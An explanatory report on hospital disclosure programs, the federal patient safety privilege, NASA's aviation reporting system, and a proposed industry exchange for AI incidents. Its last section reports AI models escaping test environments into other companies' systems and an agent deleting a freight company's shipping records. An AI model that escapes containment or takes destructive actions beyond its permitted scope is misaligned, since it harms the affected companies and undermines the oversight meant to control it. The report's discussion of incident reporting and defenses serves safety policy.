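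Even if the program caused the fall, it's hard to know which part of it did. Michigan changed its safety work at the same time and refused to settle weak claims for small sums. It also usually settled in its own name, so individual doctors rarely appeared in the federal database of malpractice payments and had less reason to resist a settlement. The health system employed nearly all of its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could decide on its own to admit fault and pay, while most hospitals need several organizations to agree.

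### Massachusetts and its comparison hospitals

*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) included a comparison group, which the Michigan study lacked. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that started a CRP around the end of 2012 with trends at similar hospitals that had not. The data ran from 2006 to 2017, covering about six years before the program started and four and a half years after.

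The results were more modest than Michigan's. Fierce Healthcare reported that the rate of new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two large academic hospitals but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals. Defense costs fell at both academic hospitals. The program did not significantly affect trends in compensation, total costs or the time to resolve a claim, and the researchers found no hospital where trends got worse. Kachalia told reporters that hospitals "really can do the right thing without increasing their liability exposure", which is a weaker claim than saying that CRPs save money.

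LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz dispute even that. They had no access to the confidential data, so they based their three criticisms on the published tables and graphs, mainly those for the first academic hospital.

The first concerns the choice of comparison hospitals. Before the CRP began, the first academic hospital was already improving significantly faster than the comparison hospitals on three of the six measures, including total costs. Its later trend could therefore differ from theirs for reasons unrelated to the CRP.

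The second is that Kachalia and colleagues inferred an effect from a significant improvement at the hospital with the program and no significant one at the comparison hospitals. But one change can narrowly pass a significance test and another narrowly fail it even when the two are similar. For defense costs, the trend improved by 0.131 on the study's scale at the academic hospital and by 0.058 at the comparison hospitals, where the change only just missed significance. The difference of 0.073 has a standard error of 0.064, so it could easily be chance. LeCraw and colleagues tested this difference directly for all six measures and found none significant.

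Their most worrying criticism is that the study measured trends but not an initial jump in costs. They estimate that compensation costs at the first academic hospital tripled as soon as the program began, relative to the comparison hospitals, and at the end of the study were still at least twice what they would have been without it. Some increase is natural, since a hospital that starts to look for errors and offer money will settle cases that would otherwise have come up years later or not at all. But if the program had only brought payments forward, costs should later have dropped below the level expected without it. In these estimates, they had not done so after four and a half years.

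Four of the original researchers, Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia, Novack and Mello, wrote in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2023) that the alternative method did not suit the questions they had studied and produced inaccurate results. They also said that they had not intended a causal analysis. Their critics welcomed that statement in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023), but complained that the agreement covering the data prevented outsiders from checking it.

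The point about the test is sound, and it removes most of the evidence that the Massachusetts programs reduced anything. The estimate of the jump is much less reliable. LeCraw and colleagues admit that they lacked the information to calculate accurate margins of error for it, and a few large settlements can greatly change one hospital's compensation costs. The critics also think that better evidence for CRPs exists, some of it from their own research in Tennessee.

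### Tennessee

Erlanger started its program in January 2009. A 2018 study of the results, led by LeCraw, used 12 years of data, according to Insurance Journal (2018). For every 1,000 hospital admissions, new claims fell from 1.07 to 0.36 and defense costs from $41,950 to $20,623. Settlement costs fell less, from $19,480 to $14,228. The median time to resolve a claim dropped from 17 months to 8.

Erlanger's doctors were not its employees, so the hospital could take responsibility only for its own part in an injury unless the doctor agreed to join in. Michigan's results had left open whether a CRP could work under those conditions, but Erlanger's seems to have worked. Patients had lawyers in 60% of the events, so the program did not depend on patients lacking legal advice.

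As at Michigan, this was a before-and-after comparison. *Medical apology laws don't reduce malpractice lawsuits* (Lesaca, 2026) describes a newer study that compared a Tennessee hospital with the rest of the state. The study appeared in 2025 in the *Journal of Patient Safety and Risk Management*, which had also published the Erlanger results. After the hospital started a CRP, its claims fell by 42% and its defense costs by 58% relative to the rest of the state.

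Lesaca does not say whether the hospital is Erlanger. If it is, adding a comparison group shrinks the estimated fall in claims from 66% to 42%, as would happen if claims were also falling elsewhere in Tennessee. It also increases the estimated fall in defense costs from 51% to 58%, as would happen if other hospitals were spending more on defense. A 42% reduction is still large, but it comes from a single hospital that chose to start a program, and the rest of the state is a rough comparison because it includes hospitals of every size and kind.

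### How often hospitals pay

Most events that enter a CRP do not involve an error. At Erlanger, 65% did not, and the hospital paid compensation in only 1% of those. Where an error had injured the patient, 43% of cases ended with an apology alone. So out of 100 events, about 35 would involve an error, and the hospital would settle about 15 of those without payment.

A demonstration project summarized by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) had similar results. The hospitals' own decision-makers judged that 30 of 125 events had all the elements of a negligence claim, meaning that substandard care had caused an injury. They thought compensation was appropriate in nine of these and a waiver of medical bills in twelve. In Massachusetts, only about 5% of nearly 1,000 events led to claims, according to Medical Economics (2026).

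These numbers help explain why the programs have not been ruinous. Many injuries are minor, and many patients want something other than money, whereas in the invented example every patient who heard about an error could expect an offer of $250,000. Patients at Erlanger who believed there had been an error most often asked for an apology, an explanation, or a change in how the hospital worked.

Payments may also be low because the hospital judges its own care. A reviewer who is unsure whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumor has an incentive to decide that one would not. Michigan's paid claims fell from 53.2 to 31.7 a year, and Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that this could raise doubts about whether the staff disclosed every error. They also offered more favorable explanations: safer care may have injured fewer people, honesty may have satisfied some patients, and lawyers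 may have come to believe the hospital when it said it had done nothing wrong. The data can't show which of these caused the decline.

### Programs that did not follow their own rules

The AHRQ project gives some reason for the doubt. Twenty of its 125 events led to a claim or lawsuit within 12 to 15 months of the end of the CRP process. Eleven of those 20 involved substandard care that had caused the injury, which is when a CRP is supposed to offer compensation, but the hospitals had done so in only three. The other eight patients heard about the injury through the program, received no offer, and went on to make a claim, so for them the CRP worked much like an apology law.

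Programs may often fail this way. Engstrom cites research suggesting that once researchers stop watching, some organizations follow the procedure only in some cases, or are less than candid with the patient. The 2017 study of the Massachusetts programs by Mello and colleagues was hopeful, but its conclusion carried a similar condition. CRICO's *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (2017) summarizes the conclusion as being that communication-and-resolution programs will not raise liability costs "when hospitals adhere to their commitment to offer compensation proactively". The researchers reported that the Massachusetts hospitals did adhere to it.

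Keeping to the procedure takes effort. *Communication-and-resolution programs* (2014) examined six early programs. The people interviewed credited the programs' success to a strong champion inside the institution, efforts to win over skeptical clinicians, and patience about results. Kachalia has called the programs "very hard to implement" well.

In 2016 the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) published a free toolkit to make it easier for hospitals to adopt communication-and-resolution programs (CRPs). The toolkit, called CANDOR (Communication and Optimal Resolution), takes a hospital through the process from the first report to the settlement and includes support for the staff involved. MedStar Health had begun using CANDOR at ten hospitals in April 2014, but David Mayer of MedStar still described CRPs as "the exception in healthcare" in a 2017 conference abstract,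 published in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. According to UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, hospital executives are seeking advice on how to respond to harm, partly because juries have recently awarded $100 million or more in some malpractice cases. However, a hospital that adopts a program can still choose not to use it in the most expensive cases.

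Hospitals with determined leaders are more likely to start a communication-and-resolution program, keep it going and let researchers study it. A hospital that gave up after a year would probably not publish its figures. The average program could therefore perform worse than the ones at Michigan and Erlanger, even if every number from those two is correct.

### How the 2007 forecast fared

Studdert, Mello and colleagues expected disclosure to prompt claims from the many injured patients who would otherwise never make one. At Michigan and Erlanger, claims and costs fell instead. In Massachusetts, a study Mello co-wrote found that the trends did not worsen, though costs may have jumped at the start. Lesaca describes a 2026 review that found limited evidence of lower or unchanged lawsuit rates, costs and settlement amounts across the programs. The forecast therefore looks too pessimistic for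 hospitals that choose to run these programs and run them seriously.

The forecast may still be right about full disclosure, because these hospitals may not have come close to it. Engstrom's figures suggest that about 1% of hospital patients suffer malpractice, or ten in every 1,000 admissions. After Erlanger started its program, patients filed 0.36 claims per 1,000 admissions. If Erlanger's care was typical, that is one claim for every 28 or so negligent injuries. Some of the other 27 patients had trivial injuries, and some settled through the program without filing a claim. But many probably never learned that an error had occurred, because nobody noticed or reported it. A CRP that found and disclosed all of those injuries would test the forecast much more severely, but no hospital has published results from one.

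The programs' effects could also change over time. The Massachusetts study covered four and a half years of the program, and Engstrom notes that other reforms of injury law have tended to lose their early benefits while their costs gradually rose. Patients and lawyers may need several years to learn that the local hospital makes offers and to adjust what they ask for.

### Whether patients are safer

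The case for CRPs as a safety measure rests on how hospitals investigate errors. Under "deny, delay, and defend", a doctor who has been told to keep quiet can't help colleagues understand what went wrong, and the facts may come out years later in a lawsuit, if at all. Under a CRP, the hospital has to find an answer within weeks because it has promised the patient one. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that such investigations are more likely to reveal safety problems, including problems with the conduct of particular staff. Boothman is an experienced advocate of CRPs who co-wrote the Michigan study while working for the health system.

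The best evidence for the argument is that the number of incidents Michigan's staff reported to risk management rose from 2,660 in the 2001 fiscal year to 15,650 in 2008. The total included near misses, because an incident could be an injury, a potential injury or any other concern. Reporting did not fall, although some had worried that it would once a report could lead to a conversation with the patient and a payment.

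But the count had already risen from 360 to 2,622 between 1998 and 2000, before the program existed, so something else was encouraging reports. A higher count is also weak evidence of how many patients were harmed, because a hospital where staff report everything can have more recorded incidents than a dangerous one where they report nothing. A report makes patients safer only if someone acts on it. If the doctor in the example reports the missed tumor and the hospital introduces second readings, the test of that change is how many tumors its doctors miss the following year.

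Researchers have rarely measured results of that kind. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a rapid review, covered 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims against doctors, including five studies on CRPs and apology laws. None of the 17 examined patient outcomes such as illness or death. The 2026 review that Lesaca describes also found little evidence of any effect on quality and safety. HealthExec's *'Sorry' doesn't mean they'll sue* credited the Massachusetts programs with improving patient safety, but a year later Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington who promotes CRPs, called the link between the programs and safety "largely theoretical".

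In a better test, outside reviewers would read a random sample of patient records from hospitals with and without a CRP and count the preventable injuries in each group before and after the programs began. This would avoid relying on what staff chose to report, but it would cost far more than a study of claims, which hospitals and their insurers already record.

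## The federal privilege for patient safety reports

A hospital that investigates an overdose may discover that two drug pumps on the same ward look alike but need different settings. Other hospitals with the same pumps won't learn of the danger unless somebody tells them. Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 so that hospitals could share such findings without handing them to plaintiffs' lawyers. The Act was meant to help hospitals learn from errors, whereas state legislators had promoted apology laws mostly to reduce lawsuits.

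The Act followed *To Err Is Human*, an Institute of Medicine report that estimated medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year and attributed most errors to faulty systems rather than reckless individuals. As the Kentucky Supreme Court recounted in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), malpractice suits were a poor way to find such faults because they deal only with negligence that has already caused damage. Hospitals that shared information about their errors also risked creating evidence against themselves.

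Under the Act, a hospital can report errors, near misses and unsafe conditions to a *patient safety organization* (PSO), an outside body that looks for patterns across its members' reports and advises them on prevention. A PSO can be a company, a nonprofit or a public body, but not a health insurer or a regulator. Hospitals choose whether to join one. AHRQ, the federal agency that published the CANDOR toolkit, keeps the official list of PSOs. The list had 108 PSOs in 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

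The Act makes these reports privileged, inadmissible as evidence and confidential, but it does not give hospitals immunity or relief from enforcement. HHS can fine anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an identifiable report. The maximum fine was $11,000 per violation as of 2014.

### What the privilege covers

The Act's name for protected material is "patient safety work product", which has nothing to do with the lawyers' work product doctrine. It includes:

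- reports and data that a hospital prepares for a PSO and actually sends to it;
- material that the PSO develops, such as an analysis of pump errors at all its member hospitals;
- the deliberations and analysis in the hospital's own system for gathering and studying information for the PSO, which is often a database.

The Act's privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, billing and discharge information, or any other original record. It also does not cover information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its PSO system, even if the hospital sends the PSO a copy. Without that rule, a hospital could make a damaging chart privileged by sending it to the PSO. Hospitals must also keep the records and make the reports that other laws require.

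The privilege has some exceptions. A judge in a criminal case can allow the use of protected material after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital can release the material if every provider identified in it agrees, and can give it to the Food and Drug Administration if it concerns a product the agency regulates. The Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* (2022) lists these exceptions. Hospitals can also share material with their accreditors and with researchers whose projects HHS has approved.

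### One overdose in three documents

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the prescribed dose of morphine. State law requires hospitals to write an incident report on every medication error and lets patients who sue obtain the report, as Kentucky law did when the state's courts first ruled on the Act. The nurse describes the overdose in three places.

In the patient's chart, she records the dose, the time, the patient's slowed breathing and the antidote. In the state-mandated report, she writes that she set the pump incorrectly and names the staff who were present. In the report to the PSO, she adds that the ward has two similar pumps with the decimal point in different places, that she was covering for an absent colleague, and that the same mistake nearly harmed another patient a week earlier.

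| What the patient's lawyer wants | Can the lawyer get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The chart | Yes | It is an original medical record |
| The state-mandated report | Yes | The federal privilege doesn't cover it, and this state has no privilege of its own for it |
| The report to the PSO | No | The hospital prepared it for the PSO and sent it |
| The PSO's analysis of pump errors | No | The PSO developed it |
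| The nurse's testimony about the overdose | Yes | She knows the facts whether or not she reported them |

In a state with its own privilege for incident reports, the lawyer might not get the state-mandated report either.

The lawyer would most like to know about the near miss, because it suggests that the hospital ignored a warning. Other hospitals with those pumps most need to know about it too. The privilege protects documents and analysis but not the fact that an incident happened, so the lawyer can still question the nurse under oath about earlier mistakes with the pump, but may not think to do so without seeing the report.

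### The court fights over the boundary

Most disputes have arisen because a hospital did not keep separate documents. Luvetta Goff died of complications from spine surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in 2011, and a surgical nurse reported the event that day. The hospital's only system for incident reports was the database it used for its patient safety organization (PSO), so the surgeons argued that the federal privilege covered the nurse's report.

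In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, the Kentucky Supreme Court rejected that argument. Kentucky required hospitals to keep incident reports, so the lead opinion held that a hospital could not make the required information privileged by storing it only in a PSO database. It directed the trial judge to read the report in private, release what an incident report would normally contain and withhold anything else that the Act protected. The dissent agreed that Goff's family was entitled to the information, but wanted it to come from the hospital's state-mandated records. It warned that hospitals would be less willing to take part if judges could sift through their safety databases.

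An Illinois appeals court had ruled the other way in 2012 on reports of medication errors at the pharmacy chain Walgreens, which also kept no separate set of reports. The rulings may differ because Illinois did not require pharmacies to file such reports.

Only three of the six judges who heard *Tibbs* accepted the lead opinion's reasoning, so the opinion set no binding precedent. Two years later, the Kentucky Supreme Court adopted a compromise in *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016). If a hospital proves that it has met its state reporting duties, judges have no reason to look in its safety database. Otherwise, a judge can inspect the database and release what a state report would usually contain.

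The court drew on new HHS guidance that described two abuses. Some hospitals and other providers kept required records only in the protected system and then refused to disclose them. Others copied required records into the system, destroyed the originals and claimed the copies were privileged.

Florida has gone further than Kentucky in opening records. In 2004 its voters approved Amendment 7, which gives patients access to records of any "adverse medical incident", including one that could have caused injury but didn't. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal privilege did not cover the hospital's incident reports, because state law required the hospital to create them and the amendment gave patients a right to see them. According to Justia's summary, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017), a hospital can't shield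 such documents by its "unilateral decision of where to place" them. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*.

Later rulings have mostly favored hospitals. In *Wiles*, a baby had trouble breathing at birth and was later diagnosed with cerebral palsy. An employee wrote a safety report twelve days after the birth. The Florida First District Court of Appeal held that the report was privileged and that the federal Act overrode Amendment 7. Unlike the reports in *Charles*, this one had gone to a PSO, and the court found that it did not describe an injury that Florida required the hospital to report.

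Kentucky's highest court protected a hospital's analysis of why a patient fell, which the hospital had sent to its PSO (Jackson Kelly, *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis*).

The Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024) is the most important of the later rulings, because it comes from a federal appeals court and rejects a test that would have made the privilege very narrow. A surgeon who had lost her job after surgical errors sued for discrimination and asked for the hospital's files on other doctors' mistakes. The trial judge ordered the hospital to hand them over because it had not created them solely for a PSO. The appeals court found no "sole purpose" requirement in the Act, so the hospital could also use the files for its own safety work. The hospital had written its reports to the state separately. The court distinguished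 *Charles* because the surgeon, unlike the patient in that case, claimed no right under state law to see the files. The trial judge then ruled the files privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

A hospital can therefore protect its analysis fairly well by keeping two sets of records. The result is least predictable in Florida. In *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc* (2023), a brief to the Florida Supreme Court, the American Association for Justice, a plaintiffs' lawyers' group, treats the *Wiles* report as one that state law required the hospital to keep but not to send to the state. On that view, a duty to keep a record is enough to defeat the privilege.

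Keeping two sets of records protects patients only if the hospital writes the reports the state requires. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* raises concerns that hospitals do not consistently follow state and Medicare reporting requirements. If the state report is missing, a patient may have no document to request unless a judge opens the safety database, as happened in Kentucky.

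### Why an uncertain privilege may not produce candor

The nurse must decide what to write within hours or days, possibly years before a court decides who can read it. The Kentucky Supreme Court ruled on the report about Goff more than three and a half years after the nurse wrote it and revised its approach two years later.

Suppose the hospital's lawyers think there is a 20% chance that a judge will order the PSO report's release. Filing a vague report would be safer for the nurse than refusing to report. She could write that the patient "received more morphine than prescribed" and leave out the pumps, the absent colleague and the near miss. The PSO would count one report either way, but it would learn almost nothing from the vague one about preventing the next overdose.

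The writer of a patient safety report is most likely to omit near misses, because hospitals, like AI developers, lose little by not disclosing them.

Many hospitals are unsure what the privilege covers. HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, and 79% responded. Among those working with a patient safety organization (PSO), 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining, but 57% found it challenging to determine what the protections covered. Nearly three-quarters of the hospitals that did not work with a PSO said uncertainty about the protections was a factor. One PSO said that some Florida hospitals were not reporting safety information because of this uncertainty. Another PSO found that providers who hesitated to submit reports would still discuss their errors in confidential meetings with other members, called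 safe tables.

The 2025 review found that some hospitals still did not trust the privilege to keep their reports out of lawsuits. The review relied on interviews with only five PSOs, four hospitals and a few experts.

Even so, legal doubt is probably not the main obstacle. In the 2019 survey, 97% of the hospitals without a PSO said the program duplicated other safety efforts, and 87% mentioned the workload. Keeping a second set of records to secure the privilege adds to that workload.

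### What hospitals say they have learned

In the inspector general's 2018 survey, 59% of general hospitals reported working with a PSO. Of those, 97% found it valuable, 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent later incidents, and 63% believed it had measurably improved safety. One hospital said an alert from its PSO about a malfunctioning medical device led it to find the device and fix the problem.

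The hospitals' answers are good evidence that they like the service but weaker evidence that patients are safer, because the hospitals had chosen to join and HHS OIG did not verify what they said. National figures show little improvement. HHS OIG found that 27% of Medicare patients in hospitals suffered harm in 2008, the year PSOs began operating, and 25% did in 2018. But most participating hospitals had belonged to a PSO for five years or less by then, so these figures can't show whether the program works.

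Part of the problem is that hospitals can't report harm they haven't noticed. Their incident reporting and other surveillance systems missed 49% of the harm events that the inspector general identified among Medicare patients in 2018.

No study cited in the 2025 review links the privilege to more reporting or less harm. The National Institutes of Health searched the literature on behalf of the inspector general and found few studies of any kind on the program's value. Some research shows that projects at individual patient safety organizations worked, but not whether hospitals would have shared less without the privilege.

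The rulings in *Tibbs* and *Charles* weakened the privilege in Kentucky and Florida but not in neighboring states, so researchers could use them to test whether the privilege encourages candor. If it does, hospitals in Kentucky and Florida should have sent PSOs fewer or vaguer reports after the rulings, relative to hospitals in neighboring states. The PSOs already hold the reports, and the Act lets approved researchers see them.

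The program has done less for patients' trust. The Act gives patients and families no role, and most of the PSOs interviewed for the 2025 review did not accept reports from them. Experts at one patient safety group feared that some hospitals report an event to a PSO solely to keep it from the family. The privilege allows hospitals to tell families what happened, as hospitals with CRPs do, but does not require it.

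### The national database

Congress wanted the lessons to spread beyond the members of each patient safety organization (PSO), so the U.S. Code requires a network of databases for analyzing national trends in medical errors, with the results open to the public. PSOs send their data to a contractor, which removes identifying details before the data enters the network.

The contractor was ready to receive data in 2012 but by 2017 had passed none on to the network, because removing identifying details also removed much of what made the data useful. AHRQ launched the public website in June 2019, fourteen years after the Act. PSOs had submitted 1.8 million records by that year, 87% of them from three organizations. CHPSO, a PSO that members of the California Hospital Association can join free, had collected more than 2.6 million reports by itself by the end of 2019.

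Participation remained low. In 2022, only three PSOs contributed to the database, which received 200,110 reports. One PSO told the inspector general that it alone collects 500,000 a year.

One reason is that some hospitals fear HHS will punish them for what they share, even though its agencies cannot see identifiable reports. Another is that the database accepts only AHRQ's standard format, which many PSOs don't use. PSOs that convert their data pay for the conversion themselves and get back mostly general trends. Another hospital could not learn from a count of overdoses by type that two pumps put the decimal point in different places.

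HHS OIG concluded in 2025 that the program's promise "remains unfulfilled" after 20 years. AHRQ accepted all four of HHS OIG's recommendations. By March 2026, AHRQ had carried out the two on involving patients and clarifying how the database protects and uses reports, according to HHS OIG's online page for *The Patient Safety Organization Program*. The other two, on coordinating the program with other safety work and using newer technology for the database, were still open.

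## Aviation's confidential reports and a proposed exchange for AI incidents

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets pilots, mechanics and anyone else in American aviation confidentially report mistakes and hazards to NASA. ASRS publishes detailed accounts of individual events, while the national database of patient safety reports gives hospitals mostly general trends. In the summer of 2026, a group of technology companies proposed an exchange for AI incidents and pointed to ASRS as a model.

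ASRS grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that United told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

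The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, started a reporting program in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to an outside agency. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

### What happens to a pilot's report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a report he filed. A controller had told him to "remain clear" of a restricted block of airspace, but another radio call drowned out part of the message. Accascina thought he had permission to enter and clipped the corner of the airspace, which broke a rule but did no harm.

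A pilot in that position fills in a form online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen the report within five working days, and an analyst may telephone the pilot with questions. NASA then sends the strip back to the pilot with a date stamp, deletes anything else that could identify the people involved, and destroys the original. Because NASA keeps no copy of the strip, it can't later reveal who wrote the report.

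If the report describes a hazard that someone should fix, the analysts send an alert, without names, to the airport, manufacturer or FAA office responsible. They also choose reports for a public database.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for the pilot. The first is a form of evidence exclusion. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using it to penalize the pilot. The second is enforcement relief, which matters when the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. If the controller had reported Accascina's plane, the FAA could still have found that Accascina broke the rule. But it would not have fined him or suspended his license if he could prove, with the returned strip, that he had reported to NASA within ten days.

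Some events fall outside these protections:

- **Accidents.** NASA passes the report, with names, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.
- **Crimes**, such as hijacking or drug running. NASA passes the report, with names, to the Justice Department and the FAA.
- **Deliberate violations.** The report stays confidential, but the FAA does not waive the penalty.
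- **Violations that reveal a lack of competence or qualification.** The FAA does not waive the penalty for these either.
- **Repeat violations.** A pilot loses the waiver if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. Filing a report does not itself count against the pilot.

The waiver does not block private lawsuits. This rarely matters, because the waiver excludes accidents and most of the events it covers cause no loss that anyone could sue over.

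The FAA reported in 2021 that nobody had ever breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) under NASA's management. To keep the staff independent, NASA does not let ASRS analysts or managers work for the FAA or an airline.

### What the reports have changed

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026 it usually received more than 10,000 a month, and the total had passed 2.3 million. Analysts had issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

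Many of the resulting fixes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that pilots would not mistake a closed stretch of pavement for one in use. Another alert concerned two charts that showed different directions for planes to circle while waiting near a navigation beacon, and the FAA arranged a correction.

NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential conversation during critical stages of a flight, and crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate and share decisions. NASA cannot order any of these changes itself. These claims are NASA's account of its own program, and it concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. The individual fixes are easier to credit to ASRS because the people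 who made them were responding to a specific alert.

The reports are a poor source of statistics, however. Filing is voluntary, and NASA does not verify what people write, according to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. In February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260. Pilots may have filed more because there are more of them, because they worry more about their licenses, or because they are in the habit of filing, so these counts don't measure how many mistakes each group made.

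Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became safer. Monthly reports to a separate program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offers better compliance and milder weather as possible reasons, but also says that fewer people may have taken part.

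An individual report is still just as useful. A pilot who notices that two charts disagree has found a hazard, even if no one knows how many other pilots noticed it.

### The proposal for AI

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, to develop open security tools for AI systems. The alliance grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 in a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). On August 4, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE).

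According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The draft followed incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's.

SAFE members would have to report an AI system that enters another organization's system without authorization or breaches confidential information, as well as some near misses. The agent that deleted the freight company's shipping records would clearly qualify, even if its developer had thought it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that such a belief "does not remove the duty to report it".

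For the freight case, the timetable would be:

1. The developer tells the freight company as soon as possible.
2. Within four business days, it sends SAFE a confidential report.
3. Within 30 days, it publishes a preliminary account of the facts, if that is appropriate.
4. Within 90 days, it provides an update on what it has fixed.

If the incident had credibly exposed data, the developer would also have 72 hours to notify its affected customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

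The developer would also have to preserve evidence, including the agent's instructions, commands and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared an agent's harness, the software that runs it, to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend defenses. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists several from the draft, such as blocking an agent's network access by default and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is unclear. Either defense might have kept the agent out of the freight company's database.

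Membership would be open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, security researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". But the companies whose incidents prompted the proposal were not in the alliance. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined by early August, and OpenAI and Anthropic had still not joined in September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*.

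The Linux Foundation took over governance of the whole Open Secure AI Alliance on September 2, 2026. SAFE was still a proposal that month, and the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments.

### No protection for companies that report

The draft offers companies no safe harbor. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a member preserves for SAFE. The developer would promptly call the freight company, which could then request a well-organized set of logs in discovery. That helps the freight company but gives the developer's lawyers a reason to advise against joining.

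The alliance could not fix this by rewriting the draft. Only a legislature or a court can create a privilege, and only a legislature or a regulator can waive the regulator's penalties. Members could promise not to sue one another over reported incidents, but that promise would not bind a freight company outside the alliance.

The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but the lack of pushback came from a group that chose to join. Much of what security teams share also concerns attacks by outsiders, whereas a SAFE report would describe the reporting company's own failure. Lawyers already try to keep such findings confidential after data breaches.

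### How the two systems compare

| Feature | ASRS | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Member organizations |
| Who receives the report | NASA, which does not regulate airlines or compete with them | SAFE itself |
| Anonymity | NASA returns the strip, deletes identifying details and destroys the original | A principle in the draft, with no working procedure yet |
| Enforcement relief | The FAA waives penalties for inadvertent violations reported within ten days | None |
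| Protection from private lawsuits | None | None |
| Events that cause serious harm | Excluded | Included |
| Duty to tell those affected | None | As soon as possible |
| Public lessons | A free database and a monthly newsletter | Recommendations and some findings, where appropriate |

The draft calls for SAFE to be independent. The Linux Foundation explains that no single vendor or part of the industry should control SAFE's findings, and that people from across the AI field should share in its governance. That would stop Nvidia, for example, from suppressing a report about its own tools. But companies would still have a say in how SAFE handles reports about companies, whereas NASA has no comparable stake in an airline's reputation.

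Anonymity would also be harder to provide. American aviation has so many pilots that a report of a misheard radio call could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so a detailed account of what a model did might identify its developer even if it doesn't name the company. Removing those details could make the report useless to other developers, as happened with many of the patient safety records.

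The two systems also have to protect against different risks. NASA told the White House budget office in 2025 that its reports come from individuals rather than businesses. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace mainly has to worry about the FAA, so a promise from that one agency removes most of the risk. The developer in the freight case has to worry about a lawsuit, its customers and possibly several regulators.

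The Linux Foundation's announcement describes ASRS as a way to analyze and respond to flight accidents, but ASRS sends accident reports elsewhere. SAFE would handle both harmless near misses and damaging break-ins through the same channel. A system closer to ASRS would accept confidential reports only about near misses and leave the deletion of the shipping records to investigators and the courts. Developers might then report near misses more freely, since their reports would be less likely to become evidence in a lawsuit.

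### Confidential reports and public lessons

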